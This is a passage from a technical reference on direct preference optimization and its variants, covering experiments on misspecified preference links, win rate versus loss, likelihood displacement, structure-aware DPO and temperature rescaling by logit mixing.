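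The trained policies have the same architecture as the teacher, so the policy class contains the optimal policy. At a shift of 0, DPO should find a policy whose margins are 40 times the teacher's. The class contains that policy too, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 40 produces it. None of the results can therefore be due to a policy class too small to represent the reward.

DPO and PoP-DPO train for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 128. PSPO and OSPO start with a short run of DPO. PSPO then refits its curve four times, with two passes after each fit. OSPO estimates the preference rate from all the other training comparisons. Kallus evaluates each policy on 2,000 new prompts, adjusts the temperature to meet a KL budget of 0.2 and averages the reward over 1,000 repetitions of the whole procedure.

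He reports the averages as curves with 90% confidence intervals, and describes the differences in words:

- **DPO** does well at a shift of 0 and deteriorates as the shift grows.
- **PoP-DPO** holds up somewhat at small shifts and then deteriorates too.
- **PSPO** earns less than OSPO but stays roughly level across the whole range.
- **OSPO** does best at every shift.

Kallus blames the logistic surrogate for PoP-DPO's decline, as we would expect of a loss with the same target as DPO's.

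A larger shift also makes the labels much noisier, so it is harder to say how much of the decline comes from the wrong link. With a reward gap of 1, the better response wins 98.2% of comparisons at a shift of 0 but only 56.0% at 1.5. Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss of a version of DPO with clipped scores by three terms, one each for the limits of the network, the failure of Bradley-Terry and the finite number of labels. In Kallus's test, increasing the shift worsens the last two.

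PSPO and OSPO are a partial control because they learn from equally noisy labels. Kallus attributes PSPO's slight decline to the noise. If noise affected all methods equally, the wrong link would explain DPO's extra decline. But the methods may not be equally sensitive to noise. The network has about 2,000 adjustable weights, twice the number of labels, and DPO makes 100 passes through the data while PSPO makes eight after its short start. DPO could be fitting individual noisy labels more closely. This is conjecture, and Kallus could test it by running DPO with the true link in place of the logistic one.

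OSPO's result at a shift of 0 also suggests that something besides the link matters. DPO's link is correct at that shift, so robustness to a wrong link cannot explain any lead OSPO has. One possible reason is that OSPO predicts each label from the labels of other comparisons, which makes it harder to fit a single label by enlarging its margin.

### The same test on a language model

For the second experiment, Kallus used Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. He trained it for one pass on the highest-rated responses to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts to produce the reference policy, which then generated two responses of up to 128 tokens to each of 5,000 prompts. He scored these responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, a publicly available reward model, and treated the scores as the true reward.

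He rescaled the reward differences to a standard deviation of 1 and drew the labels from

$$G_s(u)=0.5\,\sigma(u-s)+0.5\,\sigma(u+s),$$

which leaves out the factor of 4 in the small-network link. Each method trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. The learning rate was 0.000005. Each run used at most 400 comparisons, in batches of 4, and made only 25 updates. For PoP-DPO, each batch contained six couples of distinct comparisons.

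Kallus then generated new responses to 64 prompts at a range of temperatures, scored them with the same reward model and interpolated to a KL budget of 0.5. He repeated the experiment four times. At a shift of 0, all four methods performed similarly. As the shift grew, DPO deteriorated and the three alternatives outperformed it. PoP-DPO was the most stable of the three, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisy results.

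Kallus calls this experiment small and advises reading it qualitatively. With only four repetitions, a standard 90% $t$ interval excludes zero only if the average difference from DPO exceeds about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. With the 1,000 repetitions of the small-network test, 0.05 standard deviations would be enough.

The 64 evaluation prompts come from the same pool of 5,000 as the training prompts, so the test doesn't properly measure performance on new prompts. But if Kallus chose the 64 independently of the training batches, only about five would be among the 400 prompts used in training. The responses are new in any case, and any overlap gives every method the same advantage.

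The comparison at a fixed KL budget is also less exact than in the small-network test. If none of the temperatures reaches a divergence of 0.5, Kallus uses the nearest point, so two methods could be compared at different divergences. The divergence estimate is also approximate because it averages log-probability differences under the mixed policy, but the responses come from a sharper version of that policy, with a sampling temperature of 0.7 and the least likely tokens removed.

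Because the reward model both determines the labels and scores the results, a policy that exploits its mistakes would get a high score. That is acceptable in a test of the link alone, and Kallus says the experiment doesn't measure alignment with human preferences. The setup also favours methods that learn a link, because one increasing curve generates every label. Neither simulation includes cyclic preferences, annotators with different rewards or noise that varies between prompts. Every curve is also symmetric, so neither simulation tests the version of the pairs-of-pairs loss that uses only couples with opposite labels.

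### A milder link after rescaling

PoP-DPO deteriorates with the small network but holds up with the language model, perhaps partly because the language model's link is much closer to logistic. Dividing the shift and the rewards by four turns $G_s$ into the small-network link. A shift of 1.5 with the language model therefore gives the same curve shape as a shift of 0.375 with the small network, where Kallus found PoP-DPO fairly robust.

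The table shows the preference log-odds under each link at a shift of 1.5. Under a logistic link, doubling the reward gap doubles the log-odds.

| Reward gap | Small-network link | Language-model link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 6.69 | 2.23 |

Doubling the reward difference from 1 to 2 multiplies the log-odds by 11.5 under the small-network link and by 2.2 under the language-model link. If the reward differences are roughly normal, 95% of them are smaller than 2 in size. Over that range, the log-odds under the language-model link stay between 0.60 and 0.68 times the reward difference. The link is therefore almost a straight line through zero, and choosing the temperature after training removes the effect of its slope.

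At shifts up to 1.5, the wrong link should therefore harm DPO's performance on the language model only slightly, even with unlimited data. Larger shifts do make the labels noisier. Again assuming normal differences, the share of labels that agree with the reward model falls from 67% at a shift of 0 to 62% at 1.5. Some of DPO's decline probably comes from this noise, although it is still unclear why the other methods declined less.

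### Why PoP-DPO might have been more stable

The explanations in this subsection are conjectures, since Kallus did not run experiments to distinguish between them. The simplest is that PoP-DPO has fewer parts that can go wrong, because it needs no fitted curve, stored comparisons or sign correction.

The short run probably made this difference more important, because neither PSPO nor OSPO had much time to learn a link. OSPO had at most 400 past comparisons for its regression, a tenth of what it can store. If PSPO started from the reference policy, as is usual, it depended on its 5% logistic component until the first refit, which came no earlier than halfway through the run.

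None of this explains why PoP-DPO would do better than DPO, which is even simpler. The two methods should behave almost identically in such a short run. Adam changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update, so 25 updates can move a parameter by little more than 0.0001. The margins may well have stayed small as a result. If all the margins stay between −0.5 and 0.5, treating the logistic curve as a straight line changes an example's weight by less than 0.02, so the two methods give the examples in a batch nearly the same relative weights.

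Gradient clipping might account for some of the difference. Kallus scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds 1, and PoP-DPO's gradients are about twice as large as DPO's at the start of training, so clipping would affect them more often and limit the influence of unusual batches. If so, DPO with a lower clipping threshold should be just as stable, which would take little compute to check.

A policy that training has barely changed also needs a large temperature correction. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of $1/b$, where $b$ is the temperature. If a trained policy had a divergence of 0.005, raising it to 0.5 would require $b=0.1$, which multiplies every change in the next-token scores by ten. Random differences between training runs would grow by the same factor, and with only four runs they could change how the methods rank.

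### Other tests of altered links

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of either experiment and no other published test of PoP-DPO. Kallus has released his code, and each language-model run used a single GPU, so a replication would not be expensive.

Zhang and Ying's robot simulations are the closest comparison, because they also changed the link that generated the labels. But their methods could collect new judgements throughout training, while PoP-DPO uses a stored dataset. Xu and colleagues tested a related problem, robustness to a wrong preference model, but they altered the model their estimator uses and did not vary a known link to see how performance changed.

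### Separating extra comparisons from link robustness

PoP-DPO could improve on DPO by making better use of a limited number of labels, or by degrading less when the link is wrong. Kallus's experiments change the loss and the label noise together, so they can't distinguish these two benefits. The following design, original to this reference, could distinguish them.

Let $g(u)$ again be the log-odds for a reward difference of $u$ under the true link, which the experimenter knows because the labels are simulated. DPO with the true link has the loss $\log(1+e^{-g(s_i)})$, and the corresponding pairs-of-pairs loss is

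$$\log\big(1+e^{-[g(s_i)+g(s_j)]}\big),\qquad i\ne j.$$

If the link is logistic, $g(u)=u$ and the losses are the ordinary ones, without the diagonal terms of PoP-DPO. This gives four methods to train on the same labels:

| Assumed link | One comparison at a time | Couples of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | PoP-DPO |
| True | DPO with the true link | PoP-DPO with the true link |

Both methods in the bottom row have the correct link, so any difference between them comes from forming couples. The difference between the rows in each column is the average reward lost by assuming a logistic link. If PoP-DPO led DPO by 0.03 in average reward in both rows, the gain would come from the couples alone. A 0.03 lead in the top row only would come from robustness.

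In theory, any advantage from forming couples in the bottom row should shrink as the number of labels grows. DPO with the true link is maximum likelihood estimation, which is hard to beat with plenty of data and a fixed policy class that contains the correct policy.

To control for noise, the experimenter can generate a second set of labels for each altered link, using a logistic link with the same average agreement with the true reward. For the language-model link at a shift of 1.5, $\sigma(0.63u)$ also gives 62% agreement if reward differences are normal. Comparing DPO on the two sets would then show the effect of the curve's shape with average noise held constant. Since the language-model link is nearly logistic, the experiment should also include a more strongly curved link, such as the small-network link at a shift of 1.5, with reward differences rescaled to a standard deviation of 2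 so that most are larger than 1.

The experiment should vary how many others each comparison is paired with, while keeping the number of comparisons per update fixed. With gradient caching, an update on 64 comparisons could pair each one with 3, 15 or all 63 of the others. If extra pairings help in themselves, the reward should rise with their number even when the labels come from a logistic link. The runs should continue until performance on separate validation prompts stops improving, because the methods are too similar early in training. About 30 repetitions, evaluated on prompts not used in any part of training, would narrow the 90% interval to roughly 0.3 standard deviations on either side.

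Another experiment on the small network could test the ranking theory itself by replacing the logistic loss with $\sigma(-c(s_i+s_j))$ while holding the overall spread of the margins fixed. As $c$ grows, the objective approaches the exact AUC. By Kallus's theorems, the right policy maximises this limit under any increasing link, so a larger $c$ should reduce the error caused by a wrong link until the loss becomes too steep to optimise by gradient descent.

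## From ordering pairs to generating responses

Developers use a preference loss to train a policy on comparisons, but users see the responses that the policy generates. A policy can order the responses in each comparison well and still generate poor responses, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the link.

### Order, margin and spacing

Ordinary preference accuracy measures only the order within each pair, which is the least a loss can get right. The exact AUC also tests the order of margins across pairs. Neither directly tests the spacing of the rewards (the ratios between the gaps), which determines the policy at a fixed KL budget.

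In the A, B, C example, the true rewards are 3, 1 and 0. The table gives the policies that follow from different reward spacings, with a uniform reference and a KL budget of 0.2. All of them rank A above B and B above C.

| A's lead over B, relative to B's lead over C | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 (the true rewards) | 63.4% | 22.9% | 13.7% | 2.13 |
| Nearly 10 to 1 (DPO) | 64.3% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 2.12 |
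| Extremely large | 64.3% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 2.11 |
| 1 to 1 | 61.8% | 26.7% | 11.5% | 2.12 |
| Close to zero | 46.5% | 46.5% | 7.0% | 1.86 |

If a loss guarantees only the order within pairs, the average reward can be anywhere from 1.86 to 2.13. Ordering the margins correctly as well rules out ratios below 1 to 1 and raises the lower end to 2.11. DPO orders the margins correctly here. Its main error is to move about three percentage points from B to C, whose rewards differ by only 1, so it loses about 0.01 of a possible gain of 0.80 over the reference.

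The loss can be much larger. For small KL budgets, a policy achieves a share of the possible gain roughly equal to the correlation between the learned and true rewards, computed over responses from the reference policy. That correlation is 0.97 in the A, B, C example. It is 0.66 in the earlier chain of four responses, where annotators compared W with X, X with Y, and Z with Y, because DPO puts Z above W although W has the higher reward. With a uniform reference and a budget of 0.2, the average reward is 2.125 for the reference policy, 2.37 for DPO's policy and 2.56 for the best policy within the budget, so DPO misses over 40% of the possible gain. A larger budget would not remove the error, because DPO's policy would concentrate on Z.

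PoP-DPO would learn the same policy in the chain example. Four scores can match all three log-odds exactly, and the two losses have the same target when the policy can reach it. The correct link would recover the true gaps from the same three comparisons.

### Contextual preference accuracy

Contextual preference accuracy is Wills and colleagues' name for the share of labels that agree with the sign of the policy's margin, with ties counted as half. The context is the reference policy, so the measure records how often training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the other response. They warn that high accuracy doesn't establish better responses, since both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves.

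For example, suppose the reference generates a good response 59% of the time, a fair one 40% and a bad one 1%, and annotators compare only the good response with the fair one. One trained policy generates the three responses 66%, 33% and 1% of the time, and another generates them 20%, 10% and 70% of the time. Under both policies the good response is twice as likely as the fair one, compared with 1.475 times as likely under the reference. The two policies therefore have identical margins, contextual preference accuracy and DPO loss, although the second usually gives the bad response.

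Assuming a shared reward, perfect accuracy on every pair of responses that the reference can generate would mean that better responses have larger ratios of policy to reference probability, so the policy's average reward could not fall below the reference's. Nearly perfect accuracy does not guarantee this, because it weights pairs by their frequency in the data, not by what the trained policy generates. Suppose the reference gives a terrible response 1% of the time, and both responses in each comparison are sampled independently from the reference. Fewer than 2% of comparisons then pair the terrible response with a different one, so a policy that generates it 90% of the time could lose less than two percentage points of accuracy. If $\beta=0.1$ and annotators always reject the terrible response, getting these pairs wrong adds less than 0.01 to the average DPO loss, compared with leaving them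 tied.

A stricter test is whether the policy itself assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues examined this in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Wills and colleagues summarise the results as showing that DPO and similar methods often improve preference accuracy only modestly, possibly in part because of the reference model's influence. Writing in 2026, Wills and colleagues describe the gap between the training objective and actual performance as persistent.

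The more recent accuracy figures in *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) do not settle the matter, because the paper defines ranking error for DPO by the order of the implied rewards, not by which response is more probable under the policy. Llama-3-8B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, had a ranking accuracy of 76.6% on pairs of clearly different responses and 71.6% on pairs of more similar ones.

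### A better loss with a worse win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two requirements for evaluating a generative model using only preference data. When one response is compared with one rival, the score should increase with the probability that annotators prefer the response. When the policy generates several responses, the score should weight each by how often the policy generates it. They prove that only a win rate, or an average of some increasing function of the preference probability, meets both requirements. The DPO loss does not, so a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate.

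Their counterexample has three responses whose preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ 90% of the time, $b$ to $c$ 60% and $a$ to $c$ 93%. To rule out stale data as the cause, each comparison pairs a fresh response from the policy being evaluated with one from the reference. At $\beta=1$, the stated probabilities give:

| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference |
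|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50% |
| First policy | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.69 | 51% |
| Second policy | 80% | 0.1% | 19.9% | 0.86 | 78% |

Zhang and Ranganath report losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67% for the two policies. Those figures don't follow from the paper's probabilities, but the corrected figures also give the first policy a lower loss and a lower win rate. A developer who selected by loss would choose the first policy, which is barely better than the reference, and would think the second worse than no training.

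The second policy has a high loss because it makes $b$ 500 times less likely, which reverses the order of $b$ and $c$ by a margin of 5.5. Comparisons of $b$ with $c$ make up only 10% of the total but contribute 0.33 to the loss. They hardly affect the win rate, since annotators only weakly prefer one to the other and the policy almost never generates $b$.

Zhang and Ranganath show that a policy with a lower DPO loss can have both a lower win rate and a larger KL divergence from the reference, so the loss does not simply trade win rate for closeness to the reference. Their example is another pair of policies for the same three responses. The first generates them 60%, 7% and 33% of the time and has a loss of 0.59. The second generates them 56%, 43% and 1% of the time and has a loss of 0.64. The first policy has a slightly lower win rate (69% against 70%) and a slightly larger KL divergence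 (0.87 against 0.86).

All these policies are some way from the minimum of the loss. With a correct link, full coverage and an unrestricted policy, the exact minimiser is still the optimal policy for the RLHF objective. The mismatch matters during training, when a developer has to choose between imperfect policies. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of validation loss.

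Training directly on win rate is difficult. Zhang and Ranganath tried many versions of it on Pythia-2.8B, using reinforcement learning and a separate model as the annotator. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and access to the exact preference probabilities didn't reliably help. The reduction in loss during training predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did, so an objective that matches the goal can produce a lower win rate than one that is easier to optimise.

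At the other extreme is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which raises their probability without any link. If both responses in each comparison come from the starting model, Zhang and Ranganath prove that the ideal result of this training wins against that model at a rate of

$$\tfrac12+2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_y[w(x,y)],$$

where $w(x,y)$ is a response's average win rate against the starting model. In the A, B, C example this gives 60% at a KL divergence of 0.09, while the reward-maximising policy at a budget of 0.2 wins 64%. But one round of this training can't go much further. Even if annotators agreed on a strict ranking of a great many equally likely responses, the win rate would be about two thirds.

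### When a preferred response loses probability

Training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues studied it in 2024, and later work has confirmed it and explained some of its causes. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025), Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues trained six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared scores before and after each gradient step. The preferred response's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, as did the rejected response's. Base models seemed to behave as expected more often than models already tuned to follow instructions, but Bareilles and colleagues say this difference is far from robust.

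Bareilles and colleagues also prove that a weaker property holds, which they call local pairwise monotonicity. Suppose training has reached a strict minimum of the loss, and we add one comparison, in which $y$ beats $z$, with a very small weight $\varepsilon$. At the new minimum nearby, the lead of $y$ over $z$ is at least as large as before.

A short calculation shows why the guarantee covers the lead but not the individual responses. Let $g_y$ and $g_z$ be the gradients of the two implied rewards with respect to the model's parameters, and let $M$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at its minimum. To first order, the new comparison changes the implied rewards by

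$$\Delta h_y=\varepsilon c\,g_y^\top M^{-1}(g_y-g_z),\qquad \Delta h_z=\varepsilon c\,g_z^\top M^{-1}(g_y-g_z),$$

where $c>0$ is the rate at which the loss falls as the lead grows. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta h_y-\Delta h_z=\varepsilon c\,(g_y-g_z)^\top M^{-1}(g_y-g_z),$$

which can't be negative because $M$ is positive definite. The first change on its own can have either sign. In a model with one parameter, $M=1$, $g_y=1$, $g_z=2$ and $\varepsilon c=0.1$, the preferred response's implied reward falls by 0.1 and the rejected one's falls by 0.2. The lead grows by 0.1 even though both responses have become less likely. This can happen when two responses depend on the same parameters and the rejected one is more sensitive to them.

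The proof requires a smooth loss that always falls as the lead grows. As Bareilles and colleagues note, this excludes the hinge loss and IPO. PoP-DPO doesn't fit the framework either, because adding a comparison also changes the weights of all the comparisons paired with it, and those changes could in principle outweigh the added comparison's direct effect on its own margin.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) find that a gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current policy predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. At the start of training every margin is zero, so every predicted win rate is one half.

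By this rule, lowering a response's probability can be correct. In the A, B, C example with equally common pairs, A wins 97% of its comparisons, B 31% and C 22%. The first step therefore lowers B's probability, even though annotators usually prefer B to C. This decrease is correct because the best policy at a KL budget of 0.2 also generates B less often than the reference does and moves that probability to A.

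The rule leaves out how updating one response affects the others. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single preference pair, the preferred response and one similar to it in meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and most others barely changed. When they used many pairs at once, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute part of this decrease to correlations in meaning, which cause an update for one pair to change the likelihood of responses in another.

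These 2025 results explain likelihood displacement better than was possible in 2024, but they don't provide a general fix. A fall in the preferred response's probability is also a poor warning sign by itself, because it is harmful only if worse responses, rather than better ones, gain probability.

### Responses outside the data

The policy that gives the bad response 70% of the time illustrates a general result by Kim and colleagues. Starting from any policy that minimises the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all compared responses to a prompt by the same factor and distribute the remaining probability among uncompared responses in any way. No margin changes, so the new policy also minimises the loss.

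The result doesn't depend on the logistic curve. PoP-DPO, IPO, PSPO, OSPO and the exact AUC all use the policy only through its margins on compared pairs, so they also give the two policies the same score. Forming more couples from the same comparisons doesn't change this, because none of the couples contains the bad response.

A KL budget limits the damage. The policy that gives the good, fair and bad responses 20%, 10% and 70% of the time has a divergence of 2.6 from its reference. If the developer raises the temperature until the divergence is 0.2, those figures become 55%, 32% and 12%. That is much safer, but the bad response is still 12 times as likely as under the reference. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the implied rewards, and training has wrongly ranked the bad response highest.

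Even under the coverage assumption in Kallus's theorems, a finite dataset contains only a few of the responses that a language model could produce. The policy has to generalise to the rest from these examples, and the theorems rely on the policy class being simple enough to make this possible.

Kim and colleagues also consider high-reward responses that the reference rarely or never produces. If such a response is missing from the data, DPO has no direct signal to raise its probability. They recommend adding high-quality responses and training in rounds. After each round, the new policy becomes the reference and helps generate the next set of comparisons. If the first round in the example produced the policy that usually gives the bad response, that response would appear often in the second round's samples, and annotators would reject it.

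Fresh samples give annotators a chance to see responses that have become common during training. They don't make the loss track the win rate, since Zhang and Ranganath's counterexample already uses fresh samples.

### Structure-aware DPO

Mohri and Zhong look for a loss that is better at ordering pairs. They first show that getting close to the lowest loss a network can reach doesn't guarantee a low ranking error if the network can only score some pairs of responses a tiny margin apart. Suppose the data consist of one such pair and annotators always prefer the second response. A model that gives both responses the same score has almost the lowest loss the network can reach, but it counts as wrong under their rule for ties.

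Mohri and Zhong's example is compatible with the theorem of Wills and colleagues that a small excess loss implies accuracy close to the maximum, because the two results measure excess loss from different baselines. Wills and colleagues measure it from the best loss of any function, which is zero when annotators are unanimous. The tied model's excess is then 0.69, which is too large for their bound to give a useful guarantee about accuracy. Mohri and Zhong measure it from the best loss within the class, so their example shows a limit of the network as much as of the loss. They also prove that the problem disappears on a finite dataset with consistent labels if the model can order every pair and scale up its scores without limit.

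Their remedy, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), requires a larger margin when the responses are more different:

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(\beta s-\tau d)}\big).$$

Here $d$ is a distance between the two responses, for example one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). The parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of the effect. When $d=0$, this is ordinary DPO.

The added term changes the spacing of rewards. If annotators split three to one, DPO's loss is lowest at $\beta s=1.10$. With $\tau d=1$, the minimum moves to 1.78. Two pairs with the same split therefore have different target gaps if the distance between their responses differs. This change in spacing improves the policy only if distance contains information about reward that the labels lack. If Bradley-Terry is correct, SA-DPO introduces an error in spacing that DPO doesn't have.

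In Mohri and Zhong's tests on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, SA-DPO ranked clearly different responses with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for DPO. On the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, accuracy was 59% for DPO, 65% for SimPO (a variant with a fixed margin and no reference model) and 70% for SA-DPO. Mohri and Zhong also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on another dataset. PairRM, a model that compares responses, rated its answers to conversational prompts higher after SA-DPO than after DPO 58.5% of the time.

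The win rate is the more relevant result for generation, because the theorems cover only ranking error. But the win rate doesn't isolate the benefit of using distance, because SA-DPO's larger target margins should also move it further from the reference at the same $\beta$. A comparison at equal KL divergence would separate the two effects.

Another of Mohri and Zhong's experiments is hard to reconcile with the formula. On 100 pairs of almost identical responses, DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 with a margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 with a margin of about 6.3. They explain that SA-DPO relaxes the margin for such pairs. But the two loss functions are almost the same when the distance is near zero, and SA-DPO ended with the larger margin. Something other than the distance term probably caused the difference.

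### Rescaling the trained policy

Logit mixing, the usual shortcut for changing the temperature $b$ after training, gives the trained model's logits a weight of $1/b$ and the reference model's logits a weight of $1-1/b$. When $b$ is above 1, the result lies between the two models. When $b$ is below 1, the reference's weight is negative, so the result moves past the trained model in the direction that training took. At $b=0.5$, the mixture is twice the trained logits minus the reference logits. If training raised the odds of one token over another from 1 to 1.5, the odds become 2.25 at $b=0.5$ and about 58 at $b=0.1$.

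Extrapolation magnifies accidental changes as well as improvements. Suppose a nonsensical token has a probability of one in ten million under the reference and one in a million after training, while the other tokens have barely changed. At $b=0.5$ its probability rises to only about one in 100,000. At $b=0.1$ the tenfold increase becomes a factor of ten billion, and the model generates the token more than 99.9% of the time. Very short training runs can require temperatures this low, which is a good reason to train for longer.

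Mixing token by token also differs from rescaling whole responses. For a candidate next token $a$, with all probabilities conditional on the text so far, the exact rule is

$$\pi_b(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right)^{1/b}V_b(a),\qquad V_b(a)=\sum_{c}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid a)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid a)}\right)^{1/b},$$

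where $c$ runs over all possible continuations after $a$. Logit mixing leaves out $V_b(a)$. At $b=1$ this is harmless, because the sum is then the total probability of all continuations, which is 1. It is also harmless if $V_b$ is the same for every candidate.

To see how it can fail, suppose a response has two tokens. The first is L or R, and both models choose each half the time. After R, both models choose evenly between two endings. After L, the reference also chooses evenly, but the trained model picks the good ending 90% of the time. At $b=0.5$,

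$$V_b(L)=\frac{0.9^2+0.1^2}{0.5}=1.64,\qquad V_b(R)=1,$$

so the exact policy starts with L 62% of the time and reaches the good ending in 61% of responses. Logit mixing still starts with L half the time and reaches the good ending in 49%. At $b=0.1$ the exact policy starts with L in over 99% of responses, while logit mixing still does so in only 50%. At $b=2$ the error is small, because the exact figure is 47%.

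The approximation is therefore poor when $b$ is far below 1 and an early choice affects how much the models differ later. An early choice could easily have this effect in a long answer that commits to a method in its first sentence. Measuring the KL divergence of the mixed policy itself keeps a comparison between methods fair, but the mixed policy may still achieve a lower reward than the exact policy would at the same divergence.

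### What a better link or more comparisons could fix

The effect of adding comparisons depends on their source, because only new labels can cover responses that nobody has compared. The table assumes that labels are plentiful and that all annotators share one reward function.

| Problem | Correct link | More couples from the same labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong spacing among compared responses | Fixes it if the policy class can express the rewards | Little help with a logistic loss | Help, but a wrong link still biases the fit |
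| Wrong order of two responses compared only through a chain | Fixes it | No help | Help if annotators compare the two directly |
| DPO loss falls while win rate gets worse | No help | No help | Help if the developer uses them to measure win rate |
| Preferred and rejected responses both lose probability to worse ones | No help | No guarantee | Help if they include the responses that gain |
| Probability moves to responses that nobody compared | No help | No help | Help for the responses they include and similar ones |
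| Logit mixing differs from exact rescaling | No help | No help | No help |
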